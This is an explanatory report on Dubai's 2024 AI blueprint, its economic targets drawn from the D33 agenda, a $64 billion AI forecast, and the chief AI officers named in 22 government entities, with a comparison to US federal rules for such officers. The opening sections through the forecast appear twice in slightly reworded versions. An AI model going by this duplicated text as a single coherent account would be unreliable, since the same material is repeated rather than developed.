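# The Dubai Universal Blueprint for Artificial Intelligence and Dubai's chief AI officers

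## The April 2024 blueprint and its economic targets

The Dubai Universal Blueprint for Artificial Intelligence (DUB.AI) is a government plan to spread AI through Dubai's economy and public services. Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the emirate's crown prince, launched it on 29 April 2024 as a yearly plan with five measures for its first year. The best known was to appoint a chief AI officer, who would lead AI plans and programmes, in every department, authority and public body of the Dubai government. The launch also came with two economic figures, AED 100 billion a year and a 50% rise in productivity, which both come from an older and broader programme.

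Dubai is one of the seven emirates of the United Arab Emirates, each of which has its own ruler and government alongside the federal one. Dubai's ruler, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, is also vice president and prime minister of the federation, so the same names appear in federal and Dubai announcements. His son Sheikh Hamdan chairs Dubai's Executive Council, which works much like a cabinet, so he can give orders to the emirate's government entities. He also chairs the trustees of the Dubai Future Foundation (DFF), the government's body for future-oriented projects. A separate authority, Digital Dubai, runs the emirate's shared digital systems and data policy.

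The Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence (DCAI), which sits under DFF and helps government entities adopt AI, predates the blueprint. Sheikh Hamdan announced it on 8 June 2023. According to the government announcement *Hamdan bin Mohammed launches Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence* (protocol.dubai.ae, 2023), the centre aimed to train 1,000 employees from more than 30 entities in generative AI, run dozens of pilot projects and support more than 20 technology startups. DFF shared oversight with Digital Dubai, the electricity and water authority and the Dubai Media Council. At its first meeting, the centre announced AI task forces inside 30 government entities, according to Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Centre for AI to establish dedicated taskforces within 30 government entities*.

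### The five measures of the first phase

The official launch text, protocol.dubai.ae's *Hamdan bin Mohammed launches Dubai Universal Blueprint for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is mostly a statement of aims. Dubai wants the best environment for AI companies and talent, leadership in government use of AI, a global role in AI regulation, and the best AI applications in strategic sectors. The concrete part is a list of things to do "this year":

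- appoint a chief AI officer in every government entity, with DCAI assessing the candidates;
- open an incubator for AI and Web3 companies (Web3 is a loose name for online services built on blockchains);
- hold an AI week in schools and universities;
- introduce a commercial licence for AI firms;
- allocate land for data centres, and do it quickly.

The text contains no budget, and "this year" is the only deadline. Some of the five ideas were not new. Middle East AI News' *Dubai announces blueprint for AI impact* counted only the officers, the data-centre plan and the AI week as new initiatives. It presented the blueprint mainly as an attempt to combine programmes that various departments and free zones had announced over the years into one plan. That seems right for the incubator and the licence, which both already existed in some form at the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC),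 a financial free zone with its own legal framework.

The government named the first 22 chief AI officers in June 2024. The other four measures have more uneven histories.

The incubator, the Dubai AI Campus at DIFC, came first. Sheikh Hamdan opened it in May 2024, within weeks of the launch, and Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed inaugurates Dubai AI Campus cluster* presented the opening as part of the blueprint's first phase. But DIFC had already announced the campus and its goals in 2023. In Dubai Media Office's *DIFC to build Dubai AI & Web 3.0 Campus*, DIFC's governor, Essa Kazim, promised more than 500 startups, over 3,000 jobs and over $300 million in funds by 2028. The campus opened with 75 registered businesses and 10,000 square feet, and a second phase was to add 100,000 square feet.

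The DIFC campus has grown considerably since. On 26 October 2026, DIFC's chief executive, Arif Amiri, gave Sheikh Hamdan a progress report, which the Dubai daily Al Bayan covered in *حمدان بن محمد* (2026). The campus had attracted more than 500 AI companies, which had raised over AED 1 billion from private equity and venture capital, and the project had helped create more than 2,000 jobs. By this account, it had passed its original goals for companies and investment two years early. *H.H. Sheikh Hamdan*, an English report by the local radio station TAG 91.1, states without qualification that the campus had surpassed its five-year targets.

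The campus's record against the 2023 goals is more mixed. It has met the target for companies. On investment, AED 1 billion is about $272 million, so the campus has passed Kazim's $300 million only if "over AED 1 billion" means at least AED 1.1 billion. It is a third short of the jobs target, with two years to go. The 2,000 jobs average about four per company, so most of the 500 companies must be very small or keep few of their staff there. All the figures are DIFC's own. At the same event, Sheikh Hamdan approved new 2030 goals of more than 1,000 companies and 5,000 jobs, and reviewed plans for a purpose-built home of 100,000 square feet. DIFC had promised the same floor area for the second phase, and the building was still at the design stage in October 2026.

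The licence is harder to credit to the blueprint. According to Middle East AI News, DIFC announced an AI and coding licence in 2022 and had replaced it with an AI and Web 3.0 licence by the time of the launch. Dubai Media Office's *Dubai AI and Web3 Campus* likewise reported that the campus had "already begun issuing" such licences for activities including AI research and consultancy. The "unique AI licence" offered at the May 2024 opening also rests on DIFC's legal framework. The launch text, however, refers to a "Dubai Commercial Licence for Artificial Intelligence", which sounds as if it would cover the whole emirate. It is unclear whether Dubai ever created a separate licence for firms outside DIFC.

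Schools held their AI week from 21 to 25 April 2025, almost a year after the launch and outside the year the plan was meant to cover. More than 10,000 students from 60 Dubai schools took part, according to Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed directs Dubai AI Week to return in April 2026* (2025). Dubai's education regulator helped to organise it, and it ran alongside Dubai AI Week, a much larger set of conferences under DCAI with about 30,000 participants. Sheikh Hamdan ordered the larger event to return in April 2026 at double the size. The attendance figure for the schools' week does not measure what students learned, which was the stated purpose.

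The clearest follow-up on data centres is a private project. Dubai AI Week's *Outcomes of the Week* (2025) lists among its highlights an AED 2 billion (about $545 million) data centre that du, a telecoms company, would develop and operate with Microsoft. It does not connect the project with any land allocated under the blueprint, and it is unclear how much land Dubai has set aside, or where. The measure was a little vague from the start. In the official text, Sheikh Hamdan promised to fast-track land for data centres. In his post on X that day, reproduced in Gulf News' *Sheikh Hamdan announces launch of Dubai Universal Blueprint for Artificial Intelligence*, he promised "a comprehensive program" to attract data centres and did not mention land.

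### The promise of a yearly revision

Sheikh Hamdan in effect promised a new edition of the blueprint each year when he said, "We will annually review, update, and launch new projects". Dubai does not appear to have published an edition for 2025 or 2026.

Dubai kept introducing new measures under other names. protocol.dubai.ae's *Hamdan bin Mohammed approves new AI initiatives to fast-track Dubai’s digital transformation* (2025) describes an October 2025 package that included an AI infrastructure platform, an AI "acceleration taskforce" and a programme called Unicorn 30 (a unicorn is a private startup worth over $1 billion). In June 2026 Sheikh Hamdan reviewed a plan to bring agentic AI (systems that carry out multi-step tasks themselves) to private business. The programme aims to reach 295,000 companies, deliver 100 specialised AI assistants within two years and support 50 new agentic AI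 companies, according to Gulf News' *Sheikh Hamdan approves new digital economy initiatives*.

These packages don't include a review that reports what became of each of the five measures of 2024 and sets the next year's list. An outsider therefore has to reconstruct the plan's progress from separate announcements, as above. The packages could still be called the annual update in substance, since they are new projects and the same man approved them.

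### Where the AED 100 billion and the 50% come from

Both headline targets come from the Dubai Economic Agenda, known as D33, a plan that Sheikh Mohammed launched on 4 January 2023, almost sixteen months before the blueprint. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid launches Dubai Economic Agenda ‘D33’* gives the plan's main goal as doubling the size of Dubai's economy in a decade. It also lists 100 projects and many subsidiary targets, including "new economic value from digital transformation, at an average of AED100 billion annually" and a 50% increase in the economy's productivity "through innovation and digital solutions".

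The first target therefore covers digital transformation as a whole, which could include online commerce, digital payments, paperless government and much else that involves no AI. Neither D33 nor the blueprint sets a separate target for AI's share.

The launch text of April 2024 mostly respects this. Its closing paragraphs describe the blueprint as supporting the objectives of D33, "which seeks to generate" the AED 100 billion from digital transformation projects. Sheikh Hamdan's own statement is looser. He said that faster adoption of AI "will achieve the targets" of D33 by contributing AED 100 billion annually through the digital economy, and a reader could easily take that as a forecast of what the blueprint itself would bring in. Some of the press did. Gulf News put the sum in its launch-day subheading as something the plan would add, though it also named D33. A later article, Gulf News'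 *How Dubai is using AI to transform public services*, had the blueprint supporting D33 "by contributing Dh100 billion annually to the digital economy", which credits the sum to the blueprint and also makes the digital economy the recipient of the money when D33 has it as the source. (Dh and AED both stand for the UAE dirham.)

The AED 100 billion target is about $27 billion at the dirham's fixed exchange rate of 3.6725 to the US dollar. Dubai's gross domestic product (GDP) was an estimated AED 972 billion in 2025 at current prices, according to GDN Online's *Dubai launches 2026 economic survey as GDP nears AED1 trillion* (2026). If the AED 100 billion is a contribution to GDP, it equals about a tenth of the economy.

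That "if" matters because the D33 announcement never defines "economic value". Its overall total of AED 32 trillion suggests that the planners used such terms loosely. The total appears to be a plain sum of the ten-year targets, which add up to AED 31.95 trillion: 25.6 trillion of foreign trade, 3 trillion of domestic demand, 1 trillion of private investment, 0.7 trillion of government spending, 0.65 trillion of foreign direct investment and 1 trillion from digital transformation, at AED 100 billion a year. These targets overlap heavily, since an imported machine can count as trade, demand and investment. The digital figure may therefore be a contribution to GDP or something broader, such as total sales, and the two can differ greatly.

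The target of 50% productivity growth over ten years requires a rise of about 4.1% a year (the tenth root of 1.5 is 1.041). Doubling the whole economy over the same decade requires about 7.2% a year. If productivity means output per worker, which D33 does not specify, the two goals together imply a workforce about a third larger by 2033 (2 divided by 1.5 is 1.33). At a steady pace, productivity at the end of 2025, three years in, would have been about 13% above its starting level.

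### The $64 billion forecast

Digital Dubai and DFF added a third figure in April 2025, when they published the first Dubai State of AI Report, a review of more than 100 government use cases (specific tasks for which an entity might use AI). The press release, carried by the business news site Zawya as *Digital Dubai and Dubai Future Foundation launch inaugural Dubai State of AI*, put the potential economic impact of AI at "a cumulative amount of over AED 235 billion" by 2030. Economy Middle East's *AI to contribute over $64 billion to Dubai's economy by 2030* converted this to dollars. Its headline dropped the press release's "could" and "cumulative", but the article kept both.

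The release gives the basis for the forecast only as "internal estimates and proportional economic modelling", without explaining what is proportional to what. One plausible reading is that the modellers took an estimate for the whole UAE and scaled it by Dubai's share of the national economy. The release sets the forecast beside a national goal for AI to reach up to 14% of the country's GDP by 2030. That percentage closely matches an older forecast by the consultancy PwC, reported in Gulf News' *Biggest gainers are likely to be UAE and Saudi Arabia*, that AI would contribute almost 14% of UAE GDP in 2030. If this guess about scaling is right, the Dubai figure is based more on a consultancy's national model than on anything the 100 use cases had delivered. Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed reviews first edition of Dubai State of AI Report* (2025), the government's own news report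 on the launch, omits the AED 235 billion figure.

I would not rely on a comparison of this forecast with the D33 target to judge whether AI is on course to supply its part. The comparison would spread AED 235 billion evenly over the six years from 2025 to 2030, which gives about AED 39 billion a year, or two fifths of AED 100 billion.

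## The April 2024 blueprint and its economic targets

The Dubai Universal Blueprint for Artificial Intelligence (DUB.AI) is a government plan to spread AI through Dubai's economy and public services. Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the emirate's crown prince, launched it on 29 April 2024 as a yearly plan with five measures for its first year. The best known was to have a chief AI officer, who leads AI plans and programmes, in every department, authority and public body of the Dubai government. The two economic targets presented at the launch, AED 100 billion a year and a 50% rise in productivity, come from an older and broader programme.

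Dubai is one of the seven emirates of the United Arab Emirates, each of which has its own ruler and government alongside the federal one. Dubai's ruler, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, is also the federation's vice president and prime minister, so the same names appear in federal and Dubai announcements. His son Sheikh Hamdan chairs Dubai's Executive Council, which works much like a cabinet, and the trustees of the Dubai Future Foundation (DFF), the Dubai government's body for future-oriented projects. A separate authority, Digital Dubai, runs the emirate's shared digital systems and data policy.

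Sheikh Hamdan announced the Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence (DCAI) on 8 June 2023, before the blueprint. The centre sits under DFF and helps government entities adopt AI. According to *Hamdan bin Mohammed launches Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an announcement on the government site protocol.dubai.ae, it aimed to train 1,000 employees from more than 30 entities in generative AI, run dozens of pilot projects and support more than 20 technology startups. DFF shared oversight of the centre with Digital Dubai, the electricity and water authority and the Dubai Media Council. At its first meeting, the centre announced AI task forces inside 30 government entities, the Dubai Media Office reported in *Dubai Centre for AI to establish dedicated taskforces within 30 government entities*.

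### The five measures of the first phase

The official launch text, protocol.dubai.ae's *Hamdan bin Mohammed launches Dubai Universal Blueprint for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is mostly a statement of aims. Dubai wants the best environment for AI companies and talent, leadership in government use of AI, a global role in AI regulation, and the best AI applications in strategic sectors. The concrete part is a list of things to do that year:

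- appoint a chief AI officer in every government entity, with DCAI assessing the candidates;
- open an incubator for AI and Web3 companies (Web3 is a loose name for online services that run on blockchains);
- hold an AI week in schools and universities;
- introduce a commercial licence for AI firms;
- allocate land for data centres, and do it quickly.

The text contains no budget and no deadline more exact than the year. Middle East AI News' *Dubai announces blueprint for AI impact* counted three of the five initiatives as new: the officers, the data-centre plan and the AI week. The newsletter described the blueprint mainly as an attempt to bring together in one plan the programmes that various departments and free zones had announced over the years. That seems right for the incubator and the licence, which already existed in some form at the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC), a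 financial free zone with its own legal framework.

The government named the first 22 chief AI officers in June 2024. The other four measures have more uneven histories.

The incubator came first, when Sheikh Hamdan opened the Dubai AI Campus at DIFC in May 2024, within weeks of the launch. Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed inaugurates Dubai AI Campus cluster* presents the opening as part of the blueprint's first phase. But DIFC had already announced the campus and its goals in 2023. In Dubai Media Office's *DIFC to build Dubai AI & Web 3.0 Campus*, DIFC's governor, Essa Kazim, promised more than 500 startups, over 3,000 jobs and over $300 million in funds by 2028. At the opening, the campus had just over 75 registered businesses and covered 10,000 square feet, with a second phase of 100,000 square feet planned.

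On 26 October 2026, DIFC's chief executive, Arif Amiri, gave Sheikh Hamdan a progress report on the campus. According to *حمدان بن محمد* (2026), in the Dubai daily Al Bayan, the campus had attracted more than 500 AI companies, which had raised over AED 1 billion from private equity and venture capital, and the project had helped create more than 2,000 specialised technology jobs. The article says the campus had passed its original goals for companies and investment two years early. *H.H. Sheikh Hamdan*, from the local radio station TAG 91.1, makes the broader claim that the campus had surpassed its original five-year targets.

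Measured against the 2023 goals, the record is more mixed. The company count meets the target. AED 1 billion is about $272 million, so the campus has passed Kazim's $300 million investment target only if "over AED 1 billion" means at least AED 1.1 billion. Jobs are about a third short of the target, with two years left. Two thousand jobs across 500 companies is an average of four each, so the typical firm is either very small or employs few specialists there. All the figures are DIFC's own. At the same event, Sheikh Hamdan approved new goals for 2030 (more than 1,000 companies and 5,000 jobs) and reviewed plans for a purpose-built campus building of 100,000 square feet. DIFC had promised the same floor area for the second phase, and the building was still at the planning stage in October 2026.

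The licence is harder to credit to the blueprint. According to Middle East AI News, DIFC announced an AI and coding licence in 2022 and had replaced it with an AI and Web 3.0 licence by the time of the launch. According to Dubai Media Office's *Dubai AI and Web3 Campus*, the campus had "already begun issuing" such licences before it formally opened, for activities that included AI research and consultancy. The "unique AI licence" offered at the May 2024 opening is also based on DIFC's legal framework. In the launch text, however, officials promised a "Dubai Commercial Licence for Artificial Intelligence", which sounds as if it would cover the whole emirate. It is unclear whether Dubai ever created a separate licence for firms outside DIFC.

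Schools held their AI week from 21 to 25 April 2025, almost a year after the launch and later than planned. More than 10,000 students from 60 Dubai schools took part, according to Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed directs Dubai AI Week to return in April 2026* (2025). Dubai's education regulator helped organise the school event, which coincided with Dubai AI Week, a much larger set of conferences under DCAI with some 30,000 participants. Sheikh Hamdan ordered Dubai AI Week to return in April 2026 at double the size. Officials reported student attendance but not what the students learned, though the stated purpose was to teach AI skills.

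The clearest follow-up on data centres is a company's project. Dubai AI Week's *Outcomes of the Week* (2025) lists among the highlights an AED 2 billion (about $545 million) data centre that du, a telecoms company, would develop and operate in collaboration with Microsoft. It does not connect the project with any land allocated under the blueprint, and it is not clear how much land Dubai has set aside, or where. The measure was a little vague from the start. In the official text, Sheikh Hamdan promised to fast-track the allocation of land, but in his post on X, which appears in Gulf News' *Sheikh Hamdan announces launch of Dubai Universal Blueprint for Artificial Intelligence*, he promised "a comprehensive program" to attract data centres and did not mention land.

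### The promise of a yearly revision

Sheikh Hamdan also promised that the government would "annually review, update, and launch new projects". Dubai does not appear to have published a 2025 or 2026 edition of the blueprint.

Dubai continued to introduce new measures under other names. In October 2025 Sheikh Hamdan approved a package that included an AI infrastructure platform, an AI "acceleration taskforce" and a programme called Unicorn 30, according to protocol.dubai.ae's *Hamdan bin Mohammed approves new AI initiatives to fast-track Dubai’s digital transformation* (2025). In June 2026 he reviewed a plan to bring agentic AI (systems that carry out multi-step tasks themselves) to private business. The plan aims to reach 295,000 companies, deliver 100 specialised AI assistants within two years and support 50 agentic AI companies, according to Gulf News' *Sheikh Hamdan approves new digital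 economy initiatives*.

These packages are new projects, and the same man approved them, so one could call them the annual update in substance. But they don't include a review that reports what became of each of the five 2024 measures and sets the next year's list. Without one, an outsider has to piece together the plan's progress from separate announcements.

### Where the AED 100 billion and the 50% come from

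Both headline targets come from the Dubai Economic Agenda, or D33, a ten-year plan that Sheikh Mohammed launched on 4 January 2023, almost sixteen months before the blueprint. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid launches Dubai Economic Agenda ‘D33’*, the plan's main goal is to double the size of Dubai's economy in a decade. Its many subsidiary targets include "new economic value from digital transformation, at an average of AED100 billion annually" and a 50% increase in the economy's productivity "through innovation and digital solutions".

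So the first target covers digital transformation as a whole, which could include online commerce, digital payments, paperless government and much else that involves no AI. Neither the D33 announcement nor the blueprint's launch text sets a separate target for AI's share.

The launch text mostly presents the AED 100 billion as a D33 target. According to its closing paragraphs, the blueprint supports the objectives of D33, "which seeks to generate" the sum from digital transformation projects. Sheikh Hamdan's statement is looser. He said that faster adoption of AI "will achieve the targets" of D33 by contributing AED 100 billion annually through the digital economy, which a reader could easily take as a forecast of what the blueprint itself would bring in. Some press coverage took it that way. Gulf News' launch-day subheading said the plan would add the sum, though it also named D33. A later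 Gulf News article, *How Dubai is using AI to transform public services*, says the blueprint supports D33 "by contributing Dh100 billion annually to the digital economy". (Dh and AED both stand for the UAE dirham.) That wording credits the sum to the blueprint and makes the digital economy the recipient of the money, when in D33 it is the source.

The dirham is pegged at 3.6725 to the US dollar, so AED 100 billion is about $27 billion. Dubai's gross domestic product (GDP) was an estimated AED 972 billion in 2025 at current prices, according to GDN Online's *Dubai launches 2026 economic survey as GDP nears AED1 trillion* (2026). If the AED 100 billion is a contribution to GDP, it equals about a tenth of the 2025 figure.

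Officials never defined "economic value" in the D33 announcement, so the target of AED 100 billion a year from digital transformation could be a contribution to GDP or something broader, such as total sales, which would be much easier to reach. The agenda's overall total of AED 32 trillion suggests they used such terms loosely. It appears to be a plain sum of the ten-year targets: AED 25.6 trillion of foreign trade, 3 trillion of domestic demand, 1 trillion of private investment, 0.7 trillion of government spending, 0.65 trillion of foreign direct investment and 1 trillion from digital transformation. These add up to AED 31.95 trillion, but they overlap heavily, since an imported machine can count as trade, as demand and as investment.

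To meet the target of 50% growth over ten years, productivity would have to rise by about 4.1% a year (the tenth root of 1.5 is 1.041). At that pace, it should have been about 13% above its starting level at the end of 2025, three years in. Doubling the whole economy over the same decade takes growth of about 7.2% a year. The D33 announcement does not specify whether productivity means output per worker. If it does, the two goals together imply a workforce about a third larger by 2033 (2 divided by 1.5 is 1.33).

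### The $64 billion forecast

A third figure followed in April 2025, when Digital Dubai and DFF published the first Dubai State of AI Report, a review of more than 100 government use cases (specific tasks for which an entity might use AI). In their press release, which the business news site Zawya carried as *Digital Dubai and Dubai Future Foundation launch inaugural Dubai State of AI*, they estimated that AI could contribute "a cumulative amount of over AED 235 billion" (roughly $64 billion) by 2030. Economy Middle East's headline, *AI to contribute over $64 billion to Dubai’s economy by 2030*, omits "could" and "cumulative", although the article keeps both.

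Digital Dubai and DFF said the forecast was based on "internal estimates and proportional economic modelling", but their release did not explain what was proportional to what. One plausible reading is that the modellers took an estimate for the whole UAE and scaled it by Dubai's share of the national economy. The release does set the forecast beside a national goal for AI to reach up to 14% of the country's GDP by the end of the decade. That goal closely matches an older forecast by the consultancy PwC, which expected almost 14% in 2030, according to Gulf News' *Biggest gainers are likely to be UAE and Saudi Arabia*. If this guess about scaling is right, the Dubai figure rests more on a national model than on results from the 100 use cases. Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed reviews first edition of Dubai State of AI Report* (2025), the government press office's account of the launch,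 omits the AED 235 billion figure.

Comparing this forecast with the D33 target reveals little about whether AI is on course to supply its part. Spread evenly over the six years from 2025 to 2030, AED 235 billion is about AED 39 billion a year, or two fifths of the AED 100 billion target. But the release gives no starting year for the cumulative sum, so the yearly average could be lower. It is also unclear whether "AI implementation" covers the whole economy or only the government uses that the report reviewed, and "economic impact" is as undefined as D33's "economic value".

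Adding the two figures together would be worse, because AI is a digital technology and any value from it presumably already counts towards D33's total. Neither figure can be used to check the other, since the D33 figure is a target and the AED 235 billion is a projection. Even if they matched exactly, that would not show that either sum had reached the economy.

### Official figures since 2023

A real check on the economic targets would need official statistics. Only the Dubai Data and Statistics Establishment, part of Digital Dubai, has the authority to publish these, according to Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Data and Statistics Establishment launches economic survey*. The GDP figures it publishes include a preliminary estimate of AED 972 billion for 2025, up from AED 890 billion in 2024, and growth of 2% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Dubai Media Office's *Dubai GDP reaches AED232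 billion in Q1 2026*. But no official figure since 2023 for the size of Dubai's digital economy, or for the emirate's productivity, appears to be public.

GDP cannot substitute for either, because it rises when more people move to Dubai or prices go up, with or without any digital transformation. Comparing GDP over time also needs care. When the Dubai Media Office reported first-quarter results for 2025, it noted that statisticians were widening their survey base and recalibrating the whole GDP series. The closest digital-economy statistic covers the whole UAE. In a Dubai Media Office report that also repeated D33's AED 100 billion figure, Omar Al Olama, the federal minister of state for AI, cited a goal of raising the digital economy from 9.7% to over 20% of the UAE's GDP by 2031. He gave no baseline for Dubai alone.

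The establishment's 2026 economic survey may provide more data. It has invited over 16,000 businesses to take part in the survey, which GDN Online called a key pillar in supporting D33. Fieldwork continues until 31 December 2026, so complete results cannot appear before 2027.

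## The chief AI officers appointed in June 2024

On 29 April 2024, Sheikh Hamdan promised a chief AI officer in every Dubai government entity, and on 9 June he approved the first 22. The official announcement, the Dubai Protocol Department's *Hamdan bin Mohammed appoints 22 Chief AI Officers across government entities* (2024), lists the entities but does not name the officers.

### How the officers were chosen

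DCAI was to assess the candidates. The fullest public account of the assessment comes from Omar Al Olama, the federal AI minister and deputy managing director of DFF. He spoke on 11 June 2024 at the AI Retreat, a conference at Dubai's Museum of the Future and the first event under the blueprint. "We didn't just take IT professionals and call them AI officers," he told the audience, according to The National (2024). He said each officer had gone through "a rigorous exercise".

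Reporters quoted the next part of Al Olama's speech differently. In The National's version, the exercise was about understanding AI's capabilities and "the blind spots of it", which sounds like a course on the technology. Government Transformation's *22 Chief AI Officers appointed in Dubai government entities* reproduces a version from the newspaper Khaleej Times that sounds more like a test of the candidates. In it, Al Olama said the officers were "hand-picked" and the exercise covered "what their blind spots were". The Dubai Future Foundation's own report of the speech fits this second version better, since it mentions a "careful assessment of their skills". DCAI does not appear to have published its criteria, the number of candidates or the number it rejected.

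Al Olama did not rule out that some of the officers came from IT, and some entities probably gave the title to someone who was already doing the work. Middle East AI News' *Dubai appoints 22 Chief AI Officers* (2024) noted that Digital Dubai, the electricity and water authority and the Roads and Transport Authority (RTA) already had senior managers in charge of AI. The newsletter called the appointments "new or simply reconfirmed" and said some were made quite quickly.

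The officers took up their duties on the day of the retreat, where Sheikh Hamdan met all 22. According to Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed announces that AI Retreat will become annual fixture* (2024), he stressed the need to speed up "the government sector's alignment with the AI revolution" and told the Dubai government to implement the ideas from the event faster. He also met the entities' directors general. The official account mentions no target or deadline for the officers.

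### The entities and the known officers

The 22 entities range from the police to a university:

- **Policing, justice and emergencies:** Dubai Police, the Public Prosecution, the Judicial Council and the General Directorate of Civil Defence.
- **Utilities, transport and city services:** the Dubai Electricity and Water Authority, RTA, the Dubai Civil Aviation Authority and Dubai Municipality.
- **Health and social services:** the Dubai Health Authority, the Dubai Corporation for Ambulance Services, the Community Development Authority, the Mohammed Bin Rashid Housing Establishment and Awqaf Dubai, which looks after endowments and minors' trusts.
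- **Economy and finance:** the Department of Economy and Tourism, the Department of Finance and Dubai Customs.
- **Culture and education:** the Dubai Culture and Arts Authority and Hamdan Bin Mohammed Smart University.
- **Internal administration:** Digital Dubai, the Dubai Data and Statistics Establishment, the Dubai Government Human Resources Department and the Protocol Department.

Later publications identify at least six people in the post. *Solving the AI ROI puzzle* (2025), a survey report that the IBM Institute for Business Value produced with DFF, names Juma Al Ghaith of Dubai Customs and Mohammed AlMudharreb of RTA, who also heads RTA's corporate technical support sector. Dubai Media Office's *DCAI showcases new wave of AI solutions transforming government services* names three more who spoke on a panel about public-sector innovation at a DCAI event: Huda Al Shaikh of the Department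 of Finance, Marwan Anbar of the ambulance corporation and Fatma Alkhaja of the Dubai Health Authority. The sixth, Marwan Al Zarouni, has the slightly different title of chief executive officer of AI at the Department of Economy and Tourism.

None of these publications gives an appointment date, so some of the six may have replaced an original appointee. They also contain little information about what each person has done in the job, though Al Ghaith and AlMudharreb described how they approach it. Al Ghaith wants to change the "mindset and skillset" of business staff so that they become advocates for AI. AlMudharreb favours central control of AI because "without it there is no clear ownership".

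### Does every entity have one?

The list of chief AI officers appointed in June 2024 omits some government entities, including the Dubai Land Department and Dubai Courts, although the Judicial Council is on it. It also counts Digital Dubai and the statistics establishment separately, though the establishment is part of Digital Dubai.

DCAI's own programmes give a rough idea of the gap. The centre's 2023 task forces covered 30 entities, so at least eight of them had no officer in the first group. In October 2026 DFF launched a programme to assess possible AI uses across 33 entities, according to The National's *Dubai launches agentic AI accelerator to transform public-facing government services* (2026). At least 11 of the 33 were not on the 2024 list. Neither number is an official count of all Dubai government entities, so the real gap may be larger.

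Dubai may since have appointed AI officers in the remaining government entities. Khaleej Times' *Dubai’s AI officer in every govt department is ‘leading by example’* (2025) reported in November that every government entity now had a designated AI officer, and attributed this to Al Zarouni. But his quoted words, "Having an AI officer in every department is extremely important to us," could describe an aim as easily as a fact. No later list of entities or appointees appears to be public, so an outsider cannot confirm that the Land Department or the courts now have an AI officer.

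A meeting earlier that month does not settle the matter either. Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed meets with Chief AI Officers of government entities* (2025) reports that Sheikh Hamdan met "more than 20" chief AI officers on the sidelines of the UAE government's annual meetings in Abu Dhabi. The number suggests that the 2024 group met again, but the announcement ends by describing the post in "federal ministries and government entities", and it isn't clear how many of those present worked for Dubai.

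The same paragraph mentions a recent "knowledge journey" to the United States and an AI leadership training course, both in support of federal strategies. The course was probably the two-week Chief AI Officers' Training Programme, which the federal AI office ran with the University of Birmingham in Dubai. Halldale's *UAE Launches AI Leadership Training Program* describes it as teaching federal officials AI governance, machine learning and generative AI, with case studies from health care, energy and cybersecurity. I would therefore not count the course or the trip as training for Dubai's 22 officers, though some may have taken part.

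### Powers, budget and legal basis

The June 2024 announcement attributes the position to the blueprint. It cites no law, decree or numbered resolution, and specifies no budget, rank or reporting line. Dubai makes the legal basis of some senior appointments public. *Sheikh Hamdan appoints new CEOs at the Dubai Land Department* (Economy Middle East, 2025) reports that the department's two new sector heads were appointed under Executive Council Resolution No. 48 of 2025. A similar resolution may exist for the AI officers, but none appears to be public.

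Al Olama has described the job in two different ways. At the retreat he spoke of "every adviser in every government department". A year later, in his foreword to the IBM report, he called the chief AI officers across the UAE's government "functional leaders" who shape strategy and ensure that "every dirham invested in AI" produces results. If a department wants to buy a poor AI system, an adviser can only argue against the purchase, while someone responsible for what the money achieves would need the power to block it. It is unclear whether Dubai's officers can block a purchase or only advise against it, and whether their powers are the same in all 22 entities.

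### The American version of the post

In the United States, written federal rules cover most of these questions. Shalanda Young, then director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), issued the first set on 28 March 2024, a month before Dubai's blueprint. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024) gave each agency 60 days to designate a chief AI officer. The officer had to serve as the agency head's senior adviser on AI, manage the risks of the agency's AI and keep a yearly inventory of its use cases. At large agencies the post had to be at senior executive level, and the officer was vice-chair of an AI governance board under the deputy secretary.

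The Trump administration replaced these rules in April 2025 but kept the post (Brookings, 2025). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) said officers would now be "change agents and AI advocates" rather than overseers of bureaucracy. But *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) still gave them considerable formal power over "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

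Such systems must meet minimum safeguards, including testing and an impact assessment before deployment. The chief AI officer can waive a safeguard for a particular system, but only after a written risk assessment. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify each year that it is still valid. The agency must publish a summary of the waiver with the reasons. A small, short pilot can go ahead without the full safeguards if the officer certifies it. Most agencies must publish their inventory of AI uses at least once a year. Every agency must notify OMB within 30 days if the officer changes or the post becomes vacant.

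The public can look up what a US agency uses AI for and which safeguards its officer has waived, although agencies may follow the rules badly. Dubai does not appear to publish anything equivalent for its officers. The US rules also let an agency give the title to its existing chief information officer or chief data officer if that person has significant expertise in AI, so AlMudharreb's double role at RTA would not be unusual in an American agency.

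### Arguments for and against the post

In his November 2025 remarks, Al Zarouni argued that an officer in each department "ensures ownership, alignment and the ability to move quickly". He added that the officers meet regularly and share what they have learned. His argument is plausible. Many entities run call centres and handle complaints, so if one finds that an AI assistant gives wrong answers, the others would benefit from knowing before they buy it. A named officer also gives staff, suppliers and the Executive Council someone to ask when a project stalls.

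The evidence for this is thin, though. Al Zarouni holds the post himself, and Khaleej Times reported no example of a practice that had spread from one department to another. DCAI's task forces were also already bringing entities together before the officers were appointed. The post adds seniority and a single responsible person, so its value depends a great deal on how much authority that person has.

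Critics worry that such posts lack seniority. An American precedent is the chief data officer, which OMB required agencies to appoint in 2019 without setting a senior executive rank. Forrester's blog post *The New Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer Role* argues that the role worked inconsistently because it lacked seniority. Dubai's officers could have the same problem, since their ranks are not public. But formal rank may matter less in Dubai because the crown prince, Sheikh Hamdan, has taken a personal interest in the programme. A director general who knows that he will ask about AI has a reason to listen to the AI officer, regardless of the job description, but only while the crown prince remains interested.

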